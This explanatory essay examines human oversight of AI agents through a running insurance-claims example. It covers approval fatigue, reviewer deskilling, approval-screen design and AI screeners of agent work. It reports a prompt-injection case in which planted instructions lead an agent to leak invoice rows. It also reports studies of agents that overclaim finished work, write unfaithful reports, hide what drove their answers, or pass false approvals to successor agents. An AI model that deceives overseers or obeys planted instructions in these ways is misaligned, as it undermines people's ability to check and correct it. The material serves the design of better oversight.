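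The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in a 1983 paper, *Ironies of Automation*, that designers automate what they can and leave the rest to a person, which tends to be the hardest part. That person then has to take over in the worst conditions, with skills they rarely practise. They may also have to check the decisions of a computer that the company bought because it decides better than they do. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

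Losing situation awareness makes it even harder to take over. In a 1995 study, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris had people make navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, which then failed. People who had worked under full automation took longer than the others to decide for themselves. They had noticed the relevant facts about as well but understood them less well.

Many of these experiments used students, short sessions and artificial tasks, so they are better evidence for the direction of each effect than for its size in a claims office. The mammography studies are a partial exception, because they tested professionals on the kind of work they normally do.

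### What people approve when agents ask

Evidence about AI agents comes mostly from programming. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was designed to ask users for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that users accepted 93% of these requests, and describes *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August 2026, users were accepting 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

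A high approval rate proves little when most requests are harmless. Many users chose not to see the requests at all, which is more revealing. About 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, it replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command that could not run. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

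Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most requests with an automatic check, so it had an interest in showing that people do badly. The testers also had less to lose than people working on their own projects. Each session contained only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different testers, and those who reached 50 requests may have clicked fastest from the start. Even so, 17% is a very low rate for fresh reviewers facing an obvious danger.

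Users treat plans differently, rejecting 39% of those that Claude Code presents for approval. Some of those rejections must be matters of taste, so the figure doesn't measure how often users catch mistakes, but it shows that the same people do exercise judgment when asked what they want done. A designer could reasonably conclude that asking people a few large questions is better than asking many small ones.

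But approving a plan can create false confidence. Mitchell and colleagues cite Dhanorkar and colleagues' study of experienced developers who supervise coding agents. The developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. They also became distant from the code they had to review, and then struggled to fix even simple problems in it. These shortcuts save time when the agent follows its plan, but they don't help the reviewer notice when it doesn't.

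A claims reviewer has more to read than a programmer looking at a one-line command, and reads it in order to decide. Even so, the insurer should not assume that reviewers catch errors at a constant rate. If they catch 75% of wrongful refusals in the first half of the day and 50% in the second, they stop 7.5 of the 12 instead of 9.

### The working day of people who manage agents

Agents have been doing more work between human decisions. *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, a summary of the company's study of its own engineers, reports that the longest run of actions Claude took without human input rose from 9.8 to 21.2 actions between February and August 2025, while the number of human turns per task fell from 6.2 to 4.1. In the fan-out formula, longer neglect times let one person run more agents. An engineer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* usually has three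 or four sessions open and checks on them when necessary, but personally reviews each one when the work affects other teams.

Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) later studied a whole company working this way. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, they found that by August the agents that employees ran interactively were working six hours for every hour worked by staff. Human attention had become the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote, without checking whether it was right. Employees responded with what the study calls "meta-work", such as monitoring the agents' progress and building tools that show what the agents are doing.

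Accounts of the study differ on how long agents wait for people. Fortin (2026), in *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time*, reports that an interactive session is idle about 80% of the time, waiting for a person. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that 80% of *delays* come from waiting for people, which could be true even if delays were rare. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, reads the study as showing that agents spend more time waiting than working, which supports Fortin's version.

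Hochstein adds that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. For oversight, a waiting agent is safer because it cannot act until somebody answers. Output that nobody reads is the larger problem. Overseers also can't tell from a request how important it is. Fortin recounts that one engineer compared this to looking after a child who sounds as alarmed about an unopened juice box as about a cut finger.

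Anthropic is an extreme case, since its staff use agents more than almost anyone, but other organisations are short of reviewers too. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) notes that large software organisations already lacked review capacity before agents began proposing changes, and that no reviewer at that scale inspects the whole system.

### Losing the skill to judge

Reviewers need to know how to do the work they review. The clearest measurement of professionals losing such a skill comes from a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find polyps during colonoscopies. In examinations done *without* the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of cases before the centres introduced the AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The doctors were experienced and had each done more than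 2,000 colonoscopies.

This was not a randomised trial, so changes in patients or workload might explain part of the decline. The doctors were also using AI to help with their own work, rather than approving work an agent had finished. If the AI did cause the decline, though, approving finished work could well cause a larger one, because the reviewer practises even less of the task.

AI assistance can also hinder people who are still learning. In early 2026 Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin reported a randomised experiment at Anthropic in which 52 mostly junior programmers learned an unfamiliar software library. Those with AI assistance scored 50% on a test of what they had learned, compared with 67% for those without it. If an insurer hires reviewers who have never assessed a claim by hand, those reviewers may never acquire the skill their job depends on.

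### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues combine these findings into a stronger claim, that "oversight degrades the overseer". The more an agent does, the less its supervisor practises the task and the less they know about its current state. The supervisor begins to judge the agent's work by signs such as fluent writing or citations, and approves it more quickly.

Training could then make the problem worse, because developers commonly use human approval to train and evaluate AI systems. If tired people approve confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, developers will unintentionally train agents to produce more of both. These outputs are harder to judge carefully, so the next round of approvals will be even less reliable. An agent that could predict which parts of its work its supervisor never inspects might even hide its failures there.

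Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility, and their evidence comes from separate studies of its parts. Much of the evidence on lost skill concerns people who use AI in their own work, and some of it is weak, including a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Whether reviewing AI decisions erodes skill as much probably depends on how the reviewer works. A reviewer who checks the policyholder's form and the policy for each refusal keeps practising most of a claims handler's skill, while one who reads only summaries practises very little of it.

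One of three objections that Mitchell and colleagues answer is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns something for the user to judge, while an agent requires the user to authorise actions and keep track of a plan with many steps, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The 39% rejection rate for plans gives the objection some support, since users have evidently learned where their attention matters. But a catch rate that falls within a single session looks more like a result of fatigue or habit than of inexperience, so more experience may not fix it.

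Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with another objection, that better explanations and records will solve the problem, but they point out that explanations take attention to read, may be wrong and can sway the reader towards the agent's answer. No screen can make up for a shift that is too long or a reviewer who does not know the subject. This reply seems right, although the screen's design still affects how much a reviewer can do in four minutes.

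The last objection is that oversight will become unnecessary as developers make agents follow human intentions more reliably. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated this, that regulations require oversight now, and that training on the approvals of worn-down reviewers would reward the wrong behaviour. These are good reasons not to abandon oversight, but they don't answer a weaker and more plausible objection, that better agents can reduce harm even while their reviewers get worse. If the insurer's agents wrongly refused three customers a day instead of 12, and reviewers missed 40% of those errors instead of 25%, the number of customers who ended up wrongly refused would still fall from three a day to about one. The risk is that the insurer would come to rely on reviewers who could no longer cope if the agents suddenly got worse.

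### Protecting the reviewer's judgment

Most of the remedies Mitchell and colleagues propose change the reviewer's job rather than the agent. Some make the reviewer think before approving. For instance, a reviewer could record a provisional decision based on the policyholder's form before seeing what the agents decided, which counters automation bias. Others reduce the number of decisions the reviewer has to make, by setting firm limits within which an agent needs no approval, letting software check whatever requires no judgment, or presenting related actions together.

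A manager can also look for signs of fatigue. If review times fall while approval rates stay the same, or if reviewers stop asking for more information in serious cases, they may have stopped judging. The manager can test this more directly by planting errors and seeing whether reviewers catch them. Mitchell and colleagues warn that these checks are a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may start working to improve their measured results instead of their reviews. For example, a reviewer who knows that the manager tracks review times can leave each claim open for longer.

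The remaining proposals concern working conditions. Reviewers need breaks, rotation between tasks and regular practice without AI. They should not gain from approving the agents' work, and managers should not give them volume targets. Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining several of these measures but report no trial of the combination, so nobody knows how much of the lost attention or skill it would restore.

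Practice in assessing claims by hand would also take up review time. If each of the insurer's two reviewers spent one of their six hours on it, they could complete 150 reviews a day instead of 180. After the 120 refusals, they would have time for 30 other claims instead of 60, so the insurer would have to give up either the mismatches that its gate escalates or the random sample of payments. It could recover part of the sample by using paid claims for the practice hour. The reviewers would assess these claims without seeing the agents' answers, then compare the results, which would exercise their skills and show how often the agents overpay.

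## What the reviewer needs to see

Under the insurer's plan, a reviewer checks the assessment agent's work before any refusal letter goes out. The reviewer has the policyholder's form and four minutes for each claim. If the screen doesn't show clearly what the agents did, the reviewer will spend much of that time working it out. Approval requests commonly show only the next action, which can look harmless even when earlier steps went wrong.

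### A permitted step in a forbidden sequence

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. The agent reads a vendor's note containing planted instructions, an attack called prompt injection. It follows them and copies the raw invoice rows into a file named report.csv, then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The user allows the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary. A user who sees only this request has no reason to refuse it, but approving it sends the auditor the invoice rows the user wanted to withhold.

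Hossain and colleagues call this a *cumulative* violation, because a person can recognise it only by relating the proposed action to earlier steps. A *local* violation, such as a transfer to a forbidden recipient, is visible in the action itself. Highlighting the recipient on the screen helps with local violations but not with the invoice file.

The water-damage refusal is similar, but there is no attacker. The payment agent is allowed to send refusal letters, the policyholder is the right recipient, and the policy does exclude gradual leaks. The letter is wrong only because the extraction agent left out something that was on the form.

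### The Cumulative Consent Ledger

Hossain and colleagues designed an approval screen for such cases, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, around four principles:

- *Restate the user's intent.* The screen quotes the original restriction word for word, so the reviewer doesn't have to remember it.
- *Bind the review to the exact action.* The reviewer sees the tool, file and recipient as separate software recorded them, not as the agent described them. If any of these change after approval, the system checks again.
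- *Compose the consequence.* One statement combines the proposed action with the earlier steps that matter to it.
- *Keep every claim checkable.* Each part of that statement links to the recorded events behind it, and missing evidence appears as missing.

In the invoice case, the text above the buttons begins "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows" and adds that approval would transfer the file to the auditor. The text doesn't label this a violation, so the reviewer has to compare it with the restriction at the top of the screen.

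The statement depends on knowing where each file came from. A recorder that the agent cannot alter captures every operation the agent actually performs, and a *lineage tracker* uses these records to keep a list of ancestors for each file. When the agent writes a new file *z′* from the inputs *z₁* to *zₖ*, the new file inherits the ancestors of all of them:

L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)

The tracker keeps the raw invoice rows listed as a source of report.csv, however many intermediate files the agent creates. It never drops a sensitive source, though the agent may not have copied all of it. Before a consequential action, a monitor compares the expected effect with the user's restriction and returns "allowed", "violation", or, if the records are incomplete, "unknown".

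### Eighty reviewers and four screens

To test the screen, Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four interfaces. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, for a total of 960 decisions. The requests involved email and calendars, cloud documents or purchasing, and came after up to 12 earlier steps. The first interface, a conventional prompt, briefly described the action. The second added the action's exact details, and the third also included the original restriction and a full log in time order. The fourth, the ledger, contained the same facts as the full log but organised them differently.

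| | Conventional prompt | Exact details | Full log | Ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests approved | 55.0% | 43.3% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| Legitimate requests approved | 91.7% | 90.0% | 87.5% | 85.8% |
| Comprehension questions answered correctly | 57.1% | 67.9% | 76.7% | 81.7% |
| Median time per decision | 16.3 s | 23.4 s | 38.6 s | 33.2 s |

Giving people more information accounted for nearly three quarters of the fall in unsafe approvals. The further gain from the ledger, which reorganised that information, is uncertain. After adjusting for differences between participants and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the ledger lowered unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% credible interval runs from a fall of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8. They did not preregister the analysis and describe it as exploratory.

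The ledger made no difference when a violation depended on a link across several steps. Participants approved 7 of 30 such requests with either display. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one statement may be too brief to convey a consequence that passes through several files. With the ledger, unsafe approvals fell from 29 to 22 of 80 for cumulative violations and from 10 to 7 of 40 for local ones. Local violations can be judged without the history, so part of the benefit may have come from the layout rather than from assembling the history, though these groups are too small to tell.

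Half of the requests were malicious, a far higher share than most reviewers see. People miss more when targets are rare, so reviewers using the ledger would probably catch a smaller share of malicious requests in ordinary use. Participants with the ledger also rejected 14.2% of legitimate requests. If they did the same where only one request in 50 was malicious, about nine in ten of their rejections would be wrong.

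### The ledger's monitor as a gate

Participants always saw correct consequence statements. In practice, the monitor has to find the consequences itself, so Hossain and colleagues tested it without participants. They ran two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, through 120 malicious tasks each, based on 24 attack templates. When the monitor wasn't blocking actions, the models carried out forbidden actions in 52 and 58 of the tasks. When it blocked both violations and unknowns, the numbers fell to 6 and 7, but each model also completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks.

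In a further test, the monitor identified 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It caught 69 of the 80 cumulative violations, but only 48 when it lacked the links between files and 16 when it lacked the record of earlier steps. With incomplete records it caught 51, and blocking every "unknown" case then cut the share of legitimate tasks completed to 76.7%.

Hossain and colleagues propose that the gate block clear violations and send unknowns to a person, with a note of the missing evidence. This division of work is sensible because it gives people the cases that software cannot decide, and it would also reduce approval fatigue.

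However, the gate needs a rule that software can check against the records, and lineage only records what went into a file. "Dripping pipe" does come from the policyholder's form, so a tracker would record its origin correctly even if the file no longer mentioned the burst. The insurer needs a way to show the reviewer what an agent left out.

### Faster reviewers who are more confident when wrong

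The ledger paper raises the concern that a clear statement could itself mislead people. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports some evidence for this from three studies of 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company. The participants reviewed the work of Magentic-UI, an agent system that browses the web.

One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Of 12 completed attempts, 10 gave the wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the right answer. They had the agent's full record of text and screenshots, but found it long and repetitive.

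Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then tried three kinds of summary. Participants recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to sources, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between summaries, so the ranking is tentative. Participants who accepted wrong answers often said the process looked reasonable. A flowchart can encourage this mistake, because an agent can follow sensible steps and still misread one page.

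The last study compared the ordinary record with a new display that linked the requirements and assumptions to the evidence. Participants who found an error took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the ordinary record. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% without it, a negligible difference in a study of this size. But participants who accepted a wrong answer were more confident with the new display, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. All these estimates are imprecise because the study had so few participants.

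In the ledger study, by contrast, people's confidence matched their accuracy slightly better with the ledger than with the log. One possible reason is that the ledger's statements came from recorded events and were always right, while Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues prepared their annotations by hand from the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, their display showed a green tick beside that requirement. Nobody has yet tested how often people using the ledger would notice a false statement.

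Checking more carefully does not solve this problem by itself. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants ran tests and inspected an agent's output, but did not generate the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, although their success in finding defects varied widely. A claims reviewer could similarly check the policy number, the dates and the invoice total without reading how the leak happened.

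Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, asked 48 people to supervise agents on live websites under four arrangements. The plan-based arrangements were associated with fewer problematic actions by the agents, but people were not correspondingly better at correcting the problems that did appear. Whether they stepped in depended partly on whether they could recognise a risky moment as one that needed their judgment, so a stop button is little help to a reviewer who can't tell when to use it.

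A screen can also divide people's attention. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a split screen made it hard for people supervising an agent to follow both its written plan and its live actions. They were still less likely to fall for manipulative website designs in 14 of 16 tasks.

### What an agent's own account leaves out

The easiest thing to show a reviewer is the agent's report of what it did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compares such reports with the logs of 5,115 sessions. A typical session had 59 actions, and a typical report made four claims. On average, the reports mentioned 9.4% of the actions. Any useful report has to omit most of the log, so this figure alone does not mean the reports were misleading.

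*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) provides stronger evidence that agents' reports mislead. Agents left at least one required file entirely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of the incomplete runs ended with a report that claimed a complete review or did not disclose the gap. A reviewer who relied on these reports would usually not learn that the work was incomplete.

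An agent may also do what it reports but conclude too much from it. In a case from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), an agent used a simulated client to test whether a plugin would start, and the test finished in 19 milliseconds. The agent told the user that the plugin would start normally, but the user's next attempt hung. An accurate report would have given the test result and conditions, and listed the real start-up as unchecked.

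An agent's explanation of why it did something is harder to verify. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models multiple-choice examples in which the correct answer was always A. The models began to favour A, but their written reasoning gave other grounds and almost never mentioned the pattern. Two years later, Anthropic researchers planted hints in questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it acknowledged doing so only about a quarter of the time. Today's models may do better or worse, but a fluent explanation still doesn't prove what determined the answer.

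*HANSARD* (2026), a design for keeping evidence about multi-agent systems, deals with this by storing an agent's account of its reasoning as a document, without treating it as a cause of anything that followed. The insurer's reviewer can best use the explanation as a guide to what to check. If the assessment agent writes that it applied the exclusion because the pipe had been dripping, the reviewer knows to look up how long it had been dripping.

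### Handoffs with fixed fields

Information can be lost before it reaches the reviewer's screen, and restrictions are especially vulnerable when one agent summarises for another. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) tests what happens to a fixed restriction, such as an approval that nobody has given yet. A model acting as auditor found no loss in 120 cases when the restriction passed directly to the next agent, but found a loss in 28.3% of cases when the message put a deadline ahead of the restriction. A requirement to stop can become a caveat, or a named person's duty can become an optional check.

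Summaries can also contain approvals that the record does not support, and an agent that receives one has little reason to doubt it. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, studied agents that summarise their own history for a successor. With two open models, only 0.1% and 1.3% of the summaries contained a false approval. In affected cases, replacing the false approvals with neutral text cut the number of runs with unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 out of 120. Chu chose this comparison after seeing other results, and a later set showed a smaller fall, from 17 to 11 out of 48.

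A structured handoff limits both problems by putting facts, restrictions and interpretations in separate fields. *Handoff Debt* (2026), a paper on coding agents that take over unfinished work, gives an example that separates what software recorded from what the previous agent wrote. The recorded part lists the changed files and the latest test result. The agent's notes describe its understanding of the problem and what remains uncertain. The next agent, or a person, can then tell which statements are backed by evidence.

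Even the rule that the insurer's extraction agent must quote the policyholder on the cause could fail, because the agent could accurately quote "the pipe dripped" and leave out the rest of the answer. The handoff should include the policyholder's whole answer about the cause, with separate fields for how long the leak lasted and whether it was sudden. Software can list the documents the agent opened, and the agent can add its interpretation and any doubts.

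The reviewer still needs to see the original request even when a checker is placed after the handoff. In one arrangement in *Signed but Not Safe* (2026), a language model compares the proposed decision with the handoff. If the model flags the decision, the system attempts one repair, and it abstains after a second flag. But the checker sees the handoff and not the original request, so it would miss anything the handoff had lost.

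### Maps of which agent told which what

When several agents are involved, the reviewer also needs to know how a statement passed between them. A log can show that an agent retrieved a document and later wrote a conclusion, but as the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) explains, it may not show which passage supported the conclusion. A map can link the document to the conclusion by showing agents and documents as points, joined by lines for reading, writing and delegating. *BONSAI* (2026) combines a map with a timeline that has a lane for each agent and one for the user. A person can pause or redirect running work from the map.

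People like these maps. Experts who used *Graph of Trace* (2026), which draws the work of scientific agents as a graph, gave it an average of 4.43 for interpretability. They rated raw conversations, logs and code 2.51 for usability. The two ratings measure different qualities, and neither measures whether the experts found more errors. The flowchart's poor result in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study is a reason for caution about assuming that they did. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, however, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) found that organising the evidence from coding work into a graph helped eight AI models, in most settings, to identify decisions that a user should check.

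A map can also create false certainty. *ExecWeave* (2026) warns that people take a line between two points as evidence that one caused the other, even if the software only inferred the connection from timing. A good map marks inferred lines differently and lets the reviewer open the evidence behind each one. At the insurer, the most informative thing about a map of the original chain would have been that no line connected the policyholder's form to the assessment agent.

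### Can a screen show what happens between agents?

In *Coordination transparency* (2026), Bohr argues for overseeing the interactions between agents rather than improving interfaces. When an outcome emerges from coordination among machines, a screen designed for human decisions can make it look as if someone is in control when nobody is, which Bohr calls a "governance illusion". The proposed oversight has four components: logs of what agents exchange, live monitoring of how they coordinate, points at which someone can intervene, and limits on what the agents may do together.

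In *When Agents Coordinate* (2026), a team of agents split an eight-step calculation so that each had one step. Every run failed over a rounding rule that fell between two agents' steps and belonged to neither. The agents discussed the rule in every run but never settled it. A reviewer who checked each agent's arithmetic separately might have found nothing wrong. A map of the agents' interactions might not have been enough either. *Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation-Obligation Coupling* (2026) points out that such a graph records where an output came from, but not what work was required or who was responsible for it.

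Bohr's objection is strongest where agents choose their own partners and methods. Reid and colleagues warn that in open environments, messages between agents can gradually become unreadable to people without anyone noticing. Showing those messages to a reviewer would then be useless. The objection is weaker for the insurer's chain, where the director has fixed the order of work and the agents exchange short, readable entries. The reviewer can compare the form with those entries and see the fault between two agents.

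Bohr's remedy still involves some kind of display, because somebody has to look at the results of live monitoring and decide when to intervene, unless software does both. The proposal therefore supports adding a view of the whole chain more than it supports abandoning the view of each claim. The insurer also cannot use a pattern of coordination to explain to a particular policyholder why it refused to pay.

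### A screen for the insurance reviewer

The reviewer should first see the policyholder's account, the photographs, the plumber's invoice and the relevant policy clause, without the agents' finding. The rest of the screen appears only after the reviewer has recorded a provisional answer of "pay", "refuse" or "unsure".

| Part of the screen | What it contains for the water-damage claim |
|---|---|
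| Policyholder's account, in full | The pipe dripped for an hour, then burst and flooded the floor |
| Policy clause | The exclusion for gradual leaks, quoted in full |
| Proposed action | Refuse the whole claim under that exclusion |
| Consequence | The policyholder would receive nothing because of the entry "dripping pipe", which came from the form |
| Left out | No agent's entry mentions the burst |
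| Missing evidence | No agent recorded how long the pipe dripped |

The row for omitted material matters most here, and the ledger has no equivalent. Ordinary software can produce a rough version by marking each sentence in the form that no later entry quotes. Many of the marked sentences will be irrelevant, but the reviewer can dismiss those quickly if the form is short.

The consequence statement should come from the records and link to the relevant line of the form and to each agent's entry. The agents' explanations and a small map should be available through a link, with labels showing where they are the agents' own account or inferred. A green tick should appear only where software has checked something against a source, such as the total on the invoice.

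Reviewers need more options than approving or rejecting. Some participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study wanted to offer an alternative when the agent asked for approval. The insurance reviewer should be able to approve the refusal, hold it, correct an entry and rerun the later agents, or ask the policyholder a question.

The letter does not exist yet at this point in the chain, so the reviewer has to approve a decision on a specific claim, with a specific amount and ground for refusal. If the payment agent later prepares a letter that differs on any of these, a gate should return it to the reviewer.

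The director needs a separate screen that covers all claims. It should show how many refusals each exclusion produces per week, how often reviewers overturn them, and which agent's entry they corrected. The director could then see a rise in refusals for gradual leaks, and how many of those refusals reviewers traced to shortened descriptions of the cause.

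## What AI reviewers can do in a person's place

The director's screen shows trends across all claims, but the insurer also needs a way to choose which individual claims a reviewer opens. Its plan chooses most of them by a fixed rule that people read every refusal. If refusals double, or the director wants people to check more payments, two reviewers will no longer be enough. The usual remedy is to let software choose which cases the reviewers read.

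### Three ways to choose what a person sees

Letting the working agent ask for help takes the least extra work, because it already has the case open and people hear only about claims it rates as doubtful. But the agent then judges its own reliability. The assessment agent almost never questioned "dripping pipe", so usually nobody would have read the water-damage refusal.

A separate model can screen the work instead of a person and flag suspicious claims. The screener then judges which claims need another look, though part of that judgment belongs to whoever sets the threshold for flagging. A lower threshold catches more errors but raises more false alarms. *Jev-LiteMAS* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain in which a lightweight model called Jev decides what to flag. Flagged work goes to a larger language model, which can accept it or send it back for repair, and no person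 takes part in either decision.

The insurer can also use a fixed rule to send whole classes of case to a person. Whoever writes the rule decides, before any claim arrives, which classes those are. The survey *LLM-based Agentic Reasoning Frameworks* (Zhao, Foo and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes human feedback, which is one of the tools an agent may call, from mandatory approval, which is a constraint the agent cannot bypass.

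A rule for when to involve a person is only as fixed as the condition that triggers it. Reid and colleagues recommend human review for actions that are high-impact, irreversible, external, novel or low-confidence. Ordinary software can detect that a letter is a refusal or that a payment exceeds a limit, but deciding whether a claim is novel requires interpretation. If an agent does the interpreting, the agent is again deciding when to ask a person.

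*Human control of AI systems* (Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo, 2024) reproduces all ten levels of the automation scale that Baum and Laux discuss. At level nine, the computer does the whole job and decides what the human should be told. An insurer that uses an AI screener operates at two levels at once. People approve the flagged claims, as at level five, while all the others go through at level nine.

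### The arithmetic of screening

If a share *e* of claims contains an error, and the screener catches a share *c* of the errors, then the share of claims with an error that no person sees is:

missed = e × (1 − c)

At the insurer, *e* is 2%, or 20 wrong claims a day. If the screener flags 90% of wrong claims and 10% of sound ones, the missed share is 0.2%, or two claims a day. People receive 18 wrong claims and 98 sound ones. That makes 116, which is within the 180 they can review carefully. If they catch 80% of the errors they see, they stop about 14 of the 20. If they read only the refusals, where the assumed catch rate is 75%, they stop nine.

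False alarms make up most of the workload, since about five in six flagged claims are sound. At 2,000 claims a day, the same screener would flag 232, more than the reviewers could read.

If the screener has a blind spot for 12 of the 20 errors and flags 90% of the other eight, people stop about six. The number of flagged claims falls only from 116 to 105, so the reviewers would notice little change in their work. Reading 30 randomly chosen unflagged claims each day would reveal the difference. Over 20 working days, the reviewers would find about one error in that sample if the screener worked as first assumed, and about seven if it had the blind spot.

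The *Jev-LiteMAS* tests provide some measured rates to compare with these assumptions. Wang and colleagues planted errors in the work of a randomly chosen agent. Jev flagged 95.3% of them in mathematics and 91.3% in programming, and wrongly flagged 4.0% and 6.7% of clean cases. A small general-purpose language model raised almost no false alarms, but it caught only 61.3% and 44.7% of the errors. The table applies some of these rates to the insurer's claims for illustration only.

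| How claims reach people | Wrong claims they see | Sound claims they see | Errors they stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed screener | 18 | 98 | 14.4 |
| Assumed screener, blind to 12 errors | 7.2 | 98 | 5.8 |
| Jev's rates in mathematics | 19.1 | 39.2 | 15.3 |
| The small model's rates in programming | 8.9 | 6.6 | 7.1 |
| Fixed rule: every refusal, at the 75% catch rate for refusals | 12 | 108 | 9 |

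The small model would let 11 errors a day through unseen, and reviewers would stop fewer errors than if they ignored it and read the refusals. It would probably still impress a manager, because it would send people only 16 claims a day and more than half of those would contain errors.

Jev's rates may overstate how well it finds errors, because the errors were planted. Mistakes that agents make on their own could be harder for another model to recognise.

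### When the screener makes the same mistake

A screener can miss the same things as the working agent because it lacks information. If it reads only the summary, it cannot detect that the pipe burst, however capable it is. Giving the screener the policyholder's form supplies the missing information, but it may still misread the form in the same way as the working agent.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistake. On one public leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

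Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models also did, even after allowing for common origins. They make fewer mistakes, but a second model checking their work may be less likely to notice the ones that remain.

The 60% figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it isn't the share of the first model's errors that a second model misses. Suppose a screener works out its own answer and flags any difference. If it is wrong on half of the questions that the first model got wrong, and gives the same wrong answer on 60% of that half, it passes 30% of the errors. The assumption that the insurer's screener misses 12 errors in 20 is therefore a separate one, and pessimistic, though nobody has measured the real figure for insurance claims.

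Kim and colleagues also used leading models to grade the others. Each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same answer. This effect was stronger for models from the grader's own company. The graders also underrated models more accurate than themselves. At the insurer, a screener weaker than the assessment agent would tend to raise false alarms on the difficult claims that the agent got right.

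Taking a vote among many models does not reliably solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a legal question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The vote did worse partly because the models shared errors and partly because it gave weak models as much weight as strong ones.

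The same results suggest that the extra models would be better used to flag disagreements for a person to look into. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. The vote was wrong on 15.7%, so in about nine out of ten of its mistakes, an outvoted model had the right answer. A person who looked into every disagreement would have had a chance to find those mistakes. This works only if there are few enough disagreements for people to read, which becomes less likely with every model the insurer adds.

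Buying the second model from another company offers limited protection against shared errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. All four models got six of them wrong, and when GPT-4.1 and a Claude model gave the same wrong answer, both tended to keep giving it when asked repeatedly. The sample is too small to establish how common such shared errors are, and faulty questions could explain some of them. But the result is a reason not to treat agreement between two companies' models as proof that an answer is right.

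### Agents that see each other's answers

Agents that start with different answers can end up making the same mistake if they read one another's work. Reid and colleagues trace this to training that rewards models for agreeing with users, which can also lead them to agree with other agents. Researchers study the effect with a version of Solomon Asch's 1950s experiments, in which people went along with a unanimous wrong answer on about 32% of critical trials. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), for example, a model sees seven earlier participants give the same wrong answer before answering.

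*Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) showed that agents abandon correct judgments to follow a majority. Larger models and models confident in their first answer were better at resisting the majority, according to the summary of earlier work in *CONCAT* (2026). *CONCAT* also criticises these experiments as too tidy, because the other participants are usually unanimous or neatly opposed, while real agents give a mixture of right and wrong answers.

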